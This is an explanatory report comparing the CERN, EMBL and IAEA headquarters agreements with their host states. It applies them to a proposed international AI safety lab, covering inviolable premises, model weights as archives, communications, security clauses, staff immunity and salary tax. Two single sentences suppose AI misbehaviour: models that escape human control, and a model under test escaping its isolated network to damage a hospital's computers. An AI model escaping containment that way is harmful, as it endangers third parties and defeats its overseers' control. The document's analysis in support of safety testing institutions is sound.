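# Headquarters agreements and host-state privileges for an international AI safety lab

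## What a headquarters agreement is and why a lab would want one

A headquarters agreement is a treaty between an international organisation and its host state, the country where it has its seat. It sets out the organisation's status under that country's law, such as whether it can own a building or sign a contract in its own name, whether anyone can sue it, whether the police may enter its offices, and which taxes it and its staff must pay. Diplomats also call it a seat agreement or a host agreement. The organisations that sign these agreements are intergovernmental, meaning that states created them by treaty and that each has a legal personality separate from its members. Without special terms, an organisation would be subject to the host state's courts, tax office and immigration service much as a local company is, which would give the host state power over it that the other members lacked.

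CERN, EMBL and the IAEA are three long-lived examples. CERN, the particle physics laboratory on the French-Swiss border near Geneva, dates from 1954. Its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires it to do fundamental research, stay out of military work and publish its results. EMBL, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, followed in 1974, with headquarters in Heidelberg. It employs more than 1,800 people at six sites in five countries. The IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, is less of a laboratory. It exists to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, so far as it can, that the help it gives or supervises serves no military purpose. It sends out inspectors, but it also runs laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria.

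### The proposed AI safety lab

Some researchers and officials envisage a publicly funded lab, run by several governments, that would study advanced AI and test it for safety. It would hire people from many countries, use a great deal of computing power, and examine models that companies have not yet released, checking, for example, whether they help with cyberattacks or behave in ways that escape human control. Some of its findings would be too dangerous to publish. The founding treaties of CERN and EMBL oblige them to make results generally available, so protecting files and premises would probably matter more to an AI lab than to CERN or EMBL. The idea, often called "CERN for AI", is several years old. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites a 2022 white paper that argued for a Multilateral AI Research Institute, and *Superintelligence and the Triple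 Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a chapter by Elliot Jones on what a "CERN for AI" might address.

No treaty-based lab of this kind existed in early December 2026, although governments had agreed to or proposed related bodies during the year. On 16 July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of an intergovernmental body with its seat in Shanghai, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its announced aims are cooperation and global governance, and they do not mention laboratory research. In September, the leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked United Nations members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026)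 notes that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed the September request.

Britain, France and Japan signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published in November. Its signatories, nine governments and nine companies, committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and looked to existing networks for technical support, without founding a joint lab. The European Future AI Lab will be a shared laboratory, but its purpose is to work on frontier models and reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers, rather than to test models for safety. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the public-private venture's initial funding as over €1 billion and its expected start as the second quarter of 2027.

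### Four layers of law

An organisation's legal position rests on four layers of rules. The first is the founding treaty, the agreement among member states that creates the organisation, which tends to be brief about privileges. In CERN's convention, a single article gives the organisation legal personality in all member states and leaves privileges and immunities to separate agreements. The *Agreement establishing the European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (10 May 1973; EMBL's 2012 edition, also in the United Nations Treaty Series) goes further. It requires the state where the laboratory sits to conclude a headquarters agreement with it, and two-thirds of all the member states must approve the text, which gives the other members a say over the host's terms. Before the IAEA existed, its founders asked a Preparatory Commission, among other tasks, to recommend terms for a headquarters agreement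 to the first meeting of the Board of Governors.

CERN signed a headquarters agreement with Switzerland on 11 June 1955, about eight months after its convention took effect, and another with France in 1965, when the site spread across the border. EMBL, which has its headquarters in Germany, signed an agreement with that country in 1974 and also has host agreements with France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. The IAEA's headquarters in Vienna are covered by the *Agreement between the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Republic of Austria* (1957), and a later agreement with Austria covers its Seibersdorf laboratories. Organisations add agreements with their hosts as they grow. CERN now lists nine under the heading of its host states, including two leases, an agreement on radiation protection and another on help in emergencies.

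A headquarters agreement is, in effect, a list of exceptions to the host state's law, which otherwise applies inside the organisation's seat. The Austrian agreement contains the word "extraterritoriality", but under the same section Austrian law continues to apply inside the seat except where the agreement provides otherwise. The Swiss government has explained that at CERN, Swiss law applies on the Swiss part of the site and French law on the French part.

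A headquarters agreement binds the host state but not the other members. To secure privileges in those states, an organisation needs a multilateral protocol on privileges and immunities, the third layer. CERN did without one for half a century. "We did get by - until the system broke", its legal counsel, Eva-Maria Gröniger-Voss, told the CERN Bulletin in *New Protocol grants CERN privileges and immunities*. The problems arose during construction of the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. It needed 1,232 dipole magnets, each with some twenty major components, and more than twenty firms in about ten countries made and assembled them. The parts repeatedly crossed EU borders on their way to Geneva, and customs relief from Switzerland and France alone could no longer solve the resulting tax problems. CERN staff on assignment to suppliers would also telephone from border posts where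 officials had held them up.

CERN's member states responded with the *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* (2004). It took effect in February 2007, after the twelfth ratification, and other states joined one at a time. Belgium acceded only in 2014, according to the Dutch government's treaty record, *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* (2004). Switzerland and France stayed outside the protocol because their own agreements with CERN remain in force, and a host agreement prevails where the two conflict. The European Space Agency and the European Southern Observatory already had international status in all their member states, according to the CERN Courier's *New protocol accords CERN wider international status* (2004). The IAEA had an equivalent much earlier, in its *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959), though its Board of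 Governors could only invite members to accept it "if they see fit". An AI safety lab would not need to ship magnets, but it would face CERN's border problem early if its evaluators worked inside companies in several countries.

The fourth layer is national legislation, which the host's courts, customs posts and tax offices need in order to apply the treaty's promises. Some countries have a host-state law, a standing statute that lets the government grant privileges to international bodies without a new act for each. Britain uses the International Organisations Act 1968. When it joined the CERN protocol, ministers laid a draft order under that act before Parliament, and both Houses had to approve it. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the European Organization for Nuclear Research* (2006) includes a table that matches each article of the order with an article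 of the protocol and a power in the act. The UK government's *The International Atomic Energy Agency (Immunities and Privileges) Order 1974* (1974) rests on the same act. Britain is the seat of neither organisation, so the practical effect is small, but a host state can also use this kind of law.

### Immunities, privileges and who holds them

An immunity protects its holder from a country's courts or enforcement authorities but leaves the underlying duty in place. If CERN fails to pay a contractor, it still owes the money, and the contractor takes the claim to arbitration instead of a national court. A privilege removes the duty, so an organisation with a customs exemption owes nothing on the equipment it imports. Inviolability is an immunity that bars host authorities from entering premises or searching archives without consent. An organisation can waive an immunity, meaning give it up,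 in a particular case.

The organisation, its staff and the delegates member states send to its meetings each have a different kind of protection. The CERN protocol is fairly typical.

| Holder | Main protections | Who can waive immunity |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | Immunity from suit over official activities, with exceptions such as motor accidents; inviolable premises and archives; no direct taxes | The Council |
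| Staff | Immunity for acts done on duty, even after they leave; no national income tax on their CERN salary, which is subject to an internal tax instead; relief from immigration restrictions | The Director-General |
| The Director-General | The same, plus the position of a diplomat while in office | The Council |
| Delegates of member states | No arrest while on CERN business; immunity for official acts; inviolable official papers | The delegate's own state |

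A researcher with these terms would have immunity for a report she wrote at work but not for a car accident on the way home. Under the 1959 IAEA agreement, delegates have no protection against the authorities of the country they represent. The agreement also covers experts on missions, who may be outside specialists serving as inspectors. They cannot be arrested while on mission, and their papers are inviolable. A lab that sent borrowed specialists into AI companies would want similar protection for them. Staff and delegates are given immunity for the sake of their work. Whoever can waive it must do so where it would impede the course of justice and a waiver would not harm the purpose for which it was given.

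### Why states grant them

Gröniger-Voss gave the CERN Bulletin the classic reasons for privileges and immunities. Without them, she said, each state where CERN operates could decide who gets a work permit, restrict the entry of staff, and levy taxes on CERN's income, "that is, on the membership contributions paid by the other Member States".

Her argument about permits and entry rests on independence. CERN's convention bars staff from taking instructions from any government, but that rule would give them little protection if the host could pressure them by refusing a visa or seizing a computer. An AI safety lab would have particular reason to worry, since it might have to report that a system from one of the host's companies is dangerous.

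Her point about tax concerns fairness among the members. Suppose a lab has an annual budget of €100 million, including €20 million from the host, and spends €60 million on salaries. A 30 per cent income tax on those salaries would give the host €18 million, nearly as much as it contributed, and most of that would come from the other members' money.

Neither argument explains all the privileges. Fairness explains the tax exemptions but not immunity from legal proceedings. Independence explains immunity and inviolability, though these make it harder for anyone with a grievance against the organisation to get redress. Independence is a less convincing reason for letting a CERN physicist import furniture duty-free, which seems unlikely to protect CERN from Swiss influence. Benefits of that sort look more like an aid to recruitment or a diplomatic habit.

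The principle of functional necessity limits all this by giving an organisation only the privileges and immunities it needs for its work. The United Nations General Assembly was already using the idea in 1947, when it spoke of the privileges "essential for an efficient exercise" of the specialised agencies' functions. The founding treaties of CERN, EMBL and the IAEA all contain a version of it, and CERN's refers to such privileges and immunities, "if any", as the organisation and each member state agree to be necessary. British officials applied the same test when they assured Parliament that the CERN order granted nothing beyond what the protocol required, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office.

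CERN's wording, however, leaves the two sides to agree on what is necessary, so a good deal depends on bargaining. The founding treaty's statement of purposes sets a firmer limit. Most of the tax relief in the CERN protocol applies only to "official activities", which are defined by reference to the purposes in Article II of the convention. Drafting a purposes clause therefore also sets the scope of tax exemptions that others will negotiate years later. If an AI lab's treaty mentioned only safety research and testing, software sales would probably fall outside the exemptions, and the host could tax them.

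### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Treaty texts show what a host promised, but they are poor evidence of whether it kept the promise. Rulings by courts and arbitrators are better evidence, because they show how a clause is applied when someone contests it. The *European Molecular Biology Laboratory Arbitration* (1990), for instance, arose from a dispute between EMBL and Germany over their 1974 headquarters agreement, and dealt partly with how far the Director-General's position resembles a diplomat's. But only disputes that the parties could not settle themselves reach a court or arbitrator. The record of how an organisation and its host have dealt with each other over decades is a better guide to ordinary practice, and to pressures that no clause covers.

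There is no such record for an AI lab. The proposals show what their writers want, but no government has yet had to respond with an offer. A candidate country's statutes show what its government can legally grant. Its recent agreements with other organisations are stronger evidence, because they show what it was willing to sign. Even so, a government that gave generous terms to a physics institute might hesitate to give them to a lab that keeps unreleased AI models in a building its own police could not enter.

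## Legal personality, immunity and inviolable premises in the CERN, EMBL and IAEA agreements

CERN's agreement with Switzerland, the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche* (1955), has 31 short articles. The IAEA and Austria signed theirs two and a half years later, with 52 sections that cover details such as snow removal. Both hosts granted broad immunities with few exceptions. France's 1976 agreement with EMBL was more restrictive. It listed exceptions to immunity, required insurance and reserved a security power that France could use without consulting the laboratory.

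For EMBL, this section uses the agreement with France, signed in Paris on 3 March 1976, which covers the Grenoble site. France published it in the Journal officiel de la République française as *Décret n° 77-997 du 30 août 1977* (1977). EMBL's 1974 agreement with Germany may have different terms, so the French text is evidence of what a host has granted EMBL, but not of Germany's obligations.

| Point | CERN–Switzerland, 1955 | EMBL–France, 1976 | IAEA–Austria, 1957 |
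|---|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | Art. 1: international personality, and legal capacity in Switzerland | No clause; Art. XI of EMBL's founding treaty | s. 16: may make contracts, own property and sue |
| Law on site | No general clause; Art. 23: duty to help enforce police rules | Art. 1: French law, unless the treaties provide otherwise | ss. 7–8: Austrian law, unless an IAEA regulation displaces it |
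| Premises | Art. 3: no entry without express consent | Art. 2: inviolable, subject to Arts. 22 and 23 | s. 9: no official entry or service of legal papers without consent |
| Archives | Art. 4: archives and all documents owned or held | Art. 3: the same, wherever they are | ss. 1(n) and 21: the same, with a list of examples |
| Immunity from suit | Art. 6(1): complete, unless CERN waives it | Art. 4(1): exceptions for vehicles, some contracts, arbitral awards and staff debts | s. 19: complete, unless the IAEA waives it |
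| Search and seizure | Art. 6(2): barred | Art. 4(2): seizure barred; no mention of search | s. 20: barred |
| Communications | Art. 11: no censorship | Art. 12: no censorship | s. 15: no censorship or interception; right to use codes |
| Entry to the country | Art. 12: any nationality; immigration limits do not apply | Art. 13: host helps, unless public order stands in the way | s. 27: free and prompt visas; limits on expulsion |
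| National security | Art. 26: host may take precautions, then consults | Art. 23: host may take measures it thinks useful | s. 47: host must approach the IAEA |
| Disputes with the host | Art. 28: three arbitrators | Art. 32: three arbitrators | s. 51: three arbitrators |
| Ending the agreement | Art. 30: two years' notice if revision talks fail | Arts. 30–31: a year of talks, then two years' notice | s. 52: by mutual consent, or if the IAEA leaves |

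### Legal personality and the law on site

In Article 1 of the CERN agreement, Switzerland recognises CERN's international personality, which lets it enter into treaties with states, and its legal capacity in Switzerland, which lets it sign a lease or open a bank account there. Section 16 of the IAEA agreement lists legal capacities of this domestic kind. France's agreement with EMBL has no such article and hardly needs one, because France is a member of EMBL, and EMBL's founding treaty already lets the laboratory make contracts, own property and go to court. An AI safety lab could rely on its founding treaty in the same way only if its host joined the treaty.

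The texts differ more over whose rules apply on the premises. French legislation governs EMBL's activities in France unless the host agreement or the founding treaty provides otherwise. It also governs any terms of employment that EMBL's own staff rules leave open, and French courts hear the resulting disputes. Austrian law and the jurisdiction of Austrian courts ordinarily apply at the IAEA too, but section 8 gives the agency a way to displace them.

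The IAEA can make regulations inside its seat to establish conditions "necessary for the full execution of its functions". Any Austrian law that conflicts with a regulation stops applying there, to the extent of the conflict. If Austria thinks that the regulation goes too far, or that no conflict exists, it can take the matter to arbitration. Until the arbitrators decide, the regulation applies, and the Austrian law does not apply to the extent that the IAEA claims the two are inconsistent.

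For an AI lab, the interim rule would matter most. If the host passed a law requiring every large computing centre to give a national agency continuous access to its activity logs, a lab with section 8 powers could adopt a confidentiality regulation and refuse access at once, leaving the host to start proceedings. Without those powers, the lab would have to argue that some other clause, perhaps the one on archives, already excused it. The power applies only within the seat, and Austria may still apply reasonable fire and sanitary rules. Even with these limits, a government might hesitate to let an AI lab suspend national technology law on its own assertion. Austria made this concession to a United Nations-linked agency in 1957, and neither Switzerland nor France gave anything similar to its laboratory.

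### Premises and claims against the organisation

No Swiss official may enter CERN's land or buildings without the express consent of the Director-General or an authorised representative. Section 9 of the IAEA agreement bars Austrian officials from entering the seat "to perform any duties therein" without the Director General's consent, so a civil servant could presumably still attend a lecture. Court officers also need this consent to deliver legal papers or seize private property inside the seat, and the Director General can attach conditions to it.

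Austria must also police the site's boundary against intruders and send officers inside if the Director General asks for them. Under section 2, it must ensure that nobody dispossesses the IAEA of any part of the seat without the agency's consent. This duty would be useful to a lab whose landlord went bankrupt.

France granted EMBL a weaker form of inviolability, which Article 2 makes subject to EMBL's duty to cooperate with local authorities and to France's security powers. France may presume the Director-General's consent to entry in a fire or another disaster that calls for quick action. EMBL must not shelter anyone whom the police are pursuing for an offence just committed, or who is the subject of a warrant, a conviction or an expulsion order. The IAEA has a similar duty to keep out fugitives. CERN's agreement has only a general promise to help the administration of justice.

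Under the agreements with Switzerland and Austria, nobody can sue the organisation unless it agrees. In return, CERN (Article 24) and the IAEA (section 50) promised to provide suitable ways to settle contract disputes and other private claims. The promise is vague, and a supplier who disliked the procedure on offer could not enforce it, because only the host state and the organisation are parties to the agreement. Even when the IAEA waives its immunity, section 19 says the waiver does not extend to execution, the seizure of assets to collect a court award.

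The French rules give outsiders firmer remedies. If EMBL leaves an arbitration clause out of a written contract, it loses its immunity for that contract and the supplier can sue. If it includes one, French courts can enforce the arbitrators' award. The courts can also hear claims over accidents involving EMBL's vehicles, and a creditor can collect an employee's debt from the salary EMBL owes. If EMBL sues someone, it cannot claim immunity against a directly related counterclaim.

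Article 26 makes EMBL liable for damage that its activities cause in France, and Article 27 obliges it to insure that risk with a company that meets French requirements. If an employee has immunity for the act, EMBL is liable in the employee's place. Terms like these would suit an AI lab, whose experiments could injure people who have no contract with it, for instance if a program under test escaped its isolated network and damaged a hospital's computers. However, only the French government can demand arbitration under this article, so an injured person would first have to persuade officials to take up the case.

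Hosts also worry about claims from other states. Article 25 of the Swiss Federal Council's agreement with CERN frees Switzerland from international responsibility for what CERN does on its territory. Austria obtained the same protection in its agreement with the IAEA, except for any responsibility it bears as a member. But a treaty between a host and an organisation cannot take rights away from a third country, which could still bring a claim against the host. France secured the right to recover from EMBL whatever it is held liable for if such a claim succeeds. A host negotiating with an AI lab would be wise to ask for the same right, since harm from a leaked model could easily occur abroad.

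### Staff, visitors and the host's own citizens

CERN's entry clause, Article 12, is the most generous of the three. Switzerland must help delegates, staff and anyone else whom CERN calls to Geneva in an official capacity to enter, stay and leave, whatever their nationality. It must admit delegates regardless of its relations with their governments. The article's second paragraph exempts all of these people from federal measures that restrict foreigners' entry or control the terms of their stay.

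France also promised to help, but made an exception for reasons of public order that could justify many refusals. Austria agreed to issue visas free of charge and as promptly as possible to nine classes of people, including accredited journalists. It may not refuse entry to these people or make them leave because of their official work for the IAEA. It can expel someone who abuses the right of residence, but the foreign minister must approve the proceedings after consulting the Director General or, for a delegate, the member state concerned. The Director General may appear in the case on behalf of a staff member or expert.

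An AI lab would probably need both the Swiss and the Austrian terms. Evaluators from rival countries would want the Swiss rule when they applied to enter the host state, and the Austrian rule if they published something that embarrassed it.

Staff who are citizens of the host state are a separate problem, because its government has more power over them than over foreigners. Article 16 of the CERN agreement gives all officials and experts immunity for their official acts, whatever their nationality. France may withhold several privileges from its citizens and permanent residents, including relief from compulsory service, but it may not withhold immunity for official acts or the protection of official papers. Under the IAEA agreement, Austrian citizens have most protections only "to the extent recognized by international law as accepted by the Government". That wording leaves Austria considerable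 discretion over whether an Austrian inspector could face proceedings for something written at work. A lab that expects to recruit many host-country citizens should prefer the Swiss or French wording.

The CERN and IAEA agreements both address military service by staff who are nationals of the host state. CERN and Switzerland agreed to draw up a short list of Swiss staff whose jobs excused them from duty, and in a mobilisation the Director-General could request that others report later. The IAEA has a comparable arrangement for Austrians. An agreement for an AI safety lab should include a similar clause, because governments may one day want AI engineers in an emergency as much as they once wanted physicists.

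### National security

A host state's security service would be very interested in an unreleased model that could find flaws in government networks. All three agreements allow for security measures, and the differences between their clauses could determine whether the other protections remain effective in a crisis.

Switzerland kept the right to take all useful precautions ("toutes les précautions utiles") in the interest of its security. If it does, it must contact CERN as quickly as circumstances permit, and the two sides must agree on steps to protect CERN's interests. They do not have to agree on the precaution itself, so Swiss authorities could seal a building first and discuss CERN's losses afterwards.

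The French clause does not require consultation. France may take any measures it considers useful for its security or for public order. Article 2 makes inviolability subject to this power, so those measures could include entering the site. EMBL could ask for arbitration later, but the arbitrators would have to start from the French government's own judgment of what was useful.

Austria accepted tighter limits on its precautions, which must be "without prejudice to the independent and proper working" of the IAEA. It must also approach the agency to agree on protective measures. The clause does not specify whether Austria may act before they agree, but the phrase "as rapidly as circumstances allow" seems to leave room for urgent action. The IAEA could still object to a raid that stopped its work, because this would be hard to reconcile with independent and proper working.

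Arbitration would be a slow remedy for a raid, and under the Swiss and Austrian agreements the host might be able to obstruct it. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If France or EMBL fails to name an arbitrator within three months, the other side can ask the President of the European Court of Human Rights to appoint one. The Swiss and Austrian agreements let the President of the International Court of Justice appoint an arbitrator only when the first two cannot agree on the third, so they provide no remedy if the host never names its own. In a dispute over seized models, that gap could matter more than the wording of the security clause.

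### How the agreements start and end

CERN's agreement took effect retroactively from 3 May 1955, more than five weeks before it was signed. The French parliament authorised approval of EMBL's agreement in April 1977, thirteen months after it was signed. A lab that planned to receive sensitive files on its first day would need interim protection during such a delay.

Either side can end the CERN agreement with two years' notice, but it must first ask for a revision, and the talks must fail. The agreement sets no minimum length for the talks. France and EMBL must negotiate for a year before either can give two years' notice, so a unilateral exit takes about three years. Otherwise, their agreement lasts as long as EMBL has installations in France.

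Austria cannot end the IAEA agreement on its own. Changes need mutual consent, and the agreement ends only if both sides agree or if the permanent headquarters leaves the country. Under section 2, the IAEA alone decides whether to move its headquarters, so it can end the agreement without Austria's consent.

EMBL has less freedom to leave Germany, whatever the 1974 agreement provides. The founding treaty places EMBL's headquarters in Heidelberg, and any amendment needs the acceptance of every member state, so Germany could veto a move abroad. The members of an AI lab could avoid this by leaving the city out of the founding treaty, or by letting a majority of the council change it.

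The founding treaty also makes the headquarters state responsible for liquidating EMBL if the members dissolve it. This is sensible for microscopes and buildings, but at an AI lab it would put the host in charge of disposing of other countries' confidential results and perhaps the models themselves. The Swiss and French host agreements have no provision for the status of archives after the notice period ends. Austria's agreement keeps in force any clauses the IAEA needs for an orderly departure and for the disposal of its property.

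### Electricity and better terms for others

Under Section 12 of the IAEA agreement, which has no counterpart in the other two, Austria must use its powers to keep the agency's seat supplied with electricity, water and other services on fair terms. In a shortage, it must treat the agency's needs as being as important as those of essential government agencies. The IAEA pays no more than the lowest comparable rate that Austrian government offices pay.

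The tariff is a small benefit for an office building, but it could matter much more to an AI lab. A lab whose computers drew 20 megawatts around the clock would use about 175,000 megawatt-hours a year, so each €10 off the price per megawatt-hour would save it €1.75 million. Austria's promise applies only where public authorities supply the power or control its price, so the same clause might be worth little in a country where private companies sell electricity at market rates. Priority in a shortage would probably be more valuable, since it depends on the state's powers over supply rather than on who sells the electricity.

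Section 49(c) requires Austria to give the IAEA any better terms that it grants to another intergovernmental organisation on a similar point. The same clause would help an AI lab, whose founders cannot foresee every new technology, because the lab would receive any better terms the host later gave another organisation. However, if Austria were the host, the IAEA's clause could make the lab's first negotiation harder. Austria would have to give the IAEA any strong protection for electronic data that it granted the lab, so Austrian officials would have a reason to be careful with concessions.

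### A worked example: an office, a data hall, weights and messages

Suppose an AI safety lab rents one floor of an office block in its host's capital. Its servers, some owned and some leased, are across town in a commercial data hall, where an operator supplies power, cooling and guards to many customers. The servers store model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some of the weights belong to companies that have lent unreleased models for testing. Staff exchange encrypted messages with those companies and member governments.

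The wording of France's agreement with EMBL best suits a lab that rents its office. It protects the buildings and premises that EMBL occupies now or later for its work, apart from staff housing, so a rented floor would qualify from the day the lab moved in. Article 3 of CERN's agreement protects "les terrains et locaux de l'Organisation", which could mean premises that CERN owns or any that it uses. The agreement's tax article specifies buildings that CERN both owns and occupies. Article 3 has no such limit, which suggests that it covers rented rooms. In Vienna, the IAEA's seat is the area that the agency and Austria have defined in supplemental agreements, plus any land or buildings they add later. The boundary is clear, but a newly rented floor would not be inviolable until Austria agreed to include it.

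In a data hall, a locked room that only the lab's staff can open is probably "occupied" in the French sense. A few racks in a shared room are a harder case, because the operator's engineers pass through every day and the room also holds other customers' machines. The same doubt arises under the Swiss text, in addition to the question about rented rooms.

Section 5 of the IAEA agreement lets the agency run research and technical facilities "of any type", and section 6 lets it put them outside the headquarters area when efficient operation requires it. At the agency's request, Austria must arrange for the premises and for their inclusion in the seat, on terms that both sides agree. Once a site is part of the seat, the ban on entry, the priority for electricity and the power to make regulations also apply there.

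The *UK European Forest Institute Host Country Agreement* (2024) defines premises as "buildings or parts of buildings" that the institute uses for official purposes, with their land, "as agreed with the UK". This definition can cover a single locked room. But the need for UK agreement gives the host a say over each address, so a lab that had to move its computers quickly could go weeks without protection.

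A lab's servers may be protected even if the hall that houses them is not. CERN's property is immune from search, confiscation and other interference, wherever it is and whoever holds it. Under the same terms, police could not lawfully take a server the lab owned, even from a room they were free to enter. The IAEA has the same immunity. France's agreement with EMBL protects the organization's property, wherever it is, from confiscation and administrative constraint. This probably covers a search, although the article does not use that word.

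The IAEA agreement covers leased servers because it defines property to include anything the agency holds or administers for its statutory functions. The Swiss and French clauses do not, because they cover only the organisation's own goods. Cloud services would be harder to protect than leased servers, because the lab would control some software while the provider owned, held and maintained the machine. A government might also bypass the lab and order the provider, a private company with no immunity, to copy a disk or cut a cable.

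No drafter in the 1950s had to consider whether an AI model's weights were an archive. CERN's Article 4 protects its archives and, in general, all documents that it owns or holds. France protects the same kinds of material for EMBL, wherever they are. The IAEA's definition of archives covers records, correspondence, documents, manuscripts, pictures, films and sound recordings that the agency owns or holds.

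There is a fair case that model weights qualify as archives. The IAEA's list begins with "includes", so it is open to additions, and it already covers films and sound recordings, which also need a machine to make sense of them. The case against is that an archive records what an organisation has done or learned, while weights are used to perform tasks. On that view, a model is more like a centrifuge than a file and belongs under the property clauses. Arbitrators would probably protect weights under the IAEA and EMBL agreements, because both require interpretation in light of their main purpose, which is to let the organisation do its work fully and efficiently. The CERN agreement has no such requirement.

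Whether weights count as archives may hardly matter for those the lab produced itself, since they would otherwise be protected as property. It matters for borrowed weights because a company's model is not the lab's property, so the property clause in the Swiss and French texts would not obviously apply. The archives clause also covers documents that the organisation merely holds, so it would protect the model, but only if weights are documents. If the model is on a leased server in a shared room, the protection of premises is also doubtful, and the model's protection would depend on whether "documents", a word chosen with paper in mind, includes weights. The IAEA's wider definition of property would close most of this gap in protection.

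All the texts give weaker protection against remote copying. A security service could break into the lab's network without entering a building or removing anything. On any sensible reading, this would still violate the inviolability of the archives, and the Swiss and Austrian bans on "interference" with property should cover it too, though a host could argue that it had left the property unchanged.

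Austria promised the strongest protection for official communications. All official communications to and from the IAEA are immune from censorship and "from any other form of interception or interference with their privacy", and the agency may use codes. Switzerland and France promised only not to censor official communications, whatever the channel. Censorship ordinarily means blocking or altering a message, or examining it in order to do so, so a host that secretly copied the lab's traffic might claim that it had not censored anything. The Swiss clause also covers only "duly authenticated" communications. An AI lab could meet this requirement by digitally signing its messages, but an ordinary chat application might not qualify.

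The CERN agreement expressly gives delegates of member states, but not CERN itself, the right to use codes. A host state that later restricted strong encryption could cite that difference to argue that the lab has no right to use it. The argument would be weak because encryption is now so common, but a new agreement could rule it out with one sentence giving the lab that right.

### What a new draft should add

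Most of these gaps need only a few words. The definition of archives could read: "all records and data in any form that the Laboratory owns, holds or controls, including model weights, test results, logs and encryption keys, wherever they are and whoever stores them." Other clauses would need changes to match:

- Premises should include any building, room, locked cage or rack that the lab alone uses, whether it owns or rents the space. Protection should begin when the lab notifies the host, which could then object within a fixed period.
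- Property should include leased equipment and models on loan, as the IAEA's definition already seems to.
- The host should promise not to intercept, copy or remotely access the lab's data, and not to order a landlord, cloud provider or messaging company to do so. It should also recognise the lab's right to use encryption and keep its keys.
- Priority for electricity should follow the computers, including those outside the main seat.
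- Security measures should require prior consultation, except in a defined emergency, and either party should be able to have an outside authority appoint a missing arbitrator.
- Protection of data should outlast the agreement until the lab has moved or destroyed its files, and the host should have no right to the models if the members dissolve the lab.

An AI safety lab's founding treaty should name confidential testing as one of the lab's purposes, because those purposes can affect its tax relief. In France, EMBL's "official activities" are its administration and anything it does in line with the objectives in its founding treaty. This definition controls EMBL's relief from taxes and customs duties and the free circulation of its publications and documents, but not its immunity from suit. EMBL's arbitration with Germany also dealt partly with what counts as an official activity. If an AI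 lab's treaty copied EMBL's duty to publish its results and the lab then kept a dangerous finding secret, a tax office could argue that the secret work fell outside the lab's official activities.

Export restrictions could also stop the lab from sharing models between its own sites. Austria exempts the IAEA from prohibitions and restrictions on articles it imports or exports for official purposes, including scientific equipment. That would help with a shipment of processors, but a file sent over a network may not count as an "article". Article 9 of the French agreement is more promising because it lets EMBL transfer goods and services between its headquarters and its other sites without restrictions of any kind, and a new draft could add "data" to the list. The host can lift only its own restrictions, so a second country's export controls would still apply to anything leaving that country.

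Governments would have a serious objection to the wider definition of archives. A company under investigation could lend the lab its only copy of a model, along with the training records, so that courts could not obtain the evidence. The lab could waive its immunity, but a prosecutor should not have to depend on that. A better rule would protect only the lab's copy, preserve the company's duty to produce its own records, and bar the lab from accepting any file unless the lender has kept a copy. These limits would make the protection easier to defend as functionally necessary.

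Exactly what the three agreements protect is not clear from their main texts alone. Supplemental agreements define the boundaries of the IAEA's seat. In the official Swiss text of the CERN agreement, a footnote to the article on premises refers to letters the two sides exchanged in July and August 1973, and anyone who copies the 1955 wording should read those letters with it. The wording also does not show whether Switzerland has ever used its security clause, how often a Director-General has refused the police entry, or whether a judge would treat a set of model weights as a document.

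## How staff salaries are freed from national tax

A salary exemption is a state's promise not to tax what an organisation pays its staff. A state can exempt salaries only from its own taxes, so a physicist who works in Geneva, lives in France and holds an American passport has to consider three tax systems. Some organisations also deduct an internal tax from salaries and keep it for their own budgets.

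### Who qualifies at CERN

Article 17 of the Swiss Federal Council's 1955 agreement with CERN exempts non-Swiss officials from all tax on their CERN pay. The agreement does not define "official", but letters the two sides exchanged on the day they signed it do (Swiss Federal Council, *Briefwechsel vom 11. Juni 1955 zwischen der Schweiz und der Europäischen Organisation*, 1955). An official must have a contract of at least twelve months, hold a post in CERN's hierarchy, do no other professional work, and be paid under an employment contract rather than a special arrangement.

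Visiting scientists who do not meet all these conditions can still qualify if they are foreigners who came to Switzerland only to work temporarily for CERN and they spend more than half their time in the Geneva laboratories for at least six months out of twelve. If an AI safety lab copied these rules, a professor who kept a half-time university post would not count as an official, and a company engineer who came for a four-month evaluation would not qualify as a visitor.

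Secondment would be a bigger problem for the lab, because the exemption covers only what the organisation pays. CERN hosts scientists whose home institutes pay their salaries, and CERN's *Income tax declaration in France* says that those living in France must declare this income there. A treaty against double taxation may then settle which country taxes it. Some home institutes also send their scientists a cost-of-living allowance through CERN, and that is not exempt either. A lab that borrowed most of its evaluators from companies and national institutes would therefore benefit little from a salary exemption.

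### CERN's internal tax

Article 17 gave Swiss officials no exemption, but their position changed when CERN introduced its internal tax. CERN's *Protocol on the privileges and immunities of the European Organization for Nuclear Research* (2004) lets this tax replace national income tax in the states that join the protocol. A state can deny its own citizens some of the protocol's other privileges, such as duty-free furniture, but not the salary exemption.

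CERN says its Council approved the internal tax on 15 September 2005 and backdated it to 1 January. The proposal, CERN's *Introduction of a System of Internal Taxation of Salaries and Emoluments* (2005), cited the equality of states. This was presumably the same fairness argument that CERN's legal counsel made about states taxing other members' contributions.

CERN's *Staff Rules and Regulations* (2007, updated to September 2016) set out how CERN calculates its internal tax. CERN starts with everything it pays a person, apart from items such as duty travel and entertainment expenses. It subtracts family benefits, removal costs and the international indemnity, an allowance for staff recruited from outside the area. It then applies a scale of rates to the remainder and deducts the tax before paying the salary. The Director-General adjusts the scale from time to time, and CERN's *Adjustment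 of the internal tax scale* records the adjustment for January 2024.

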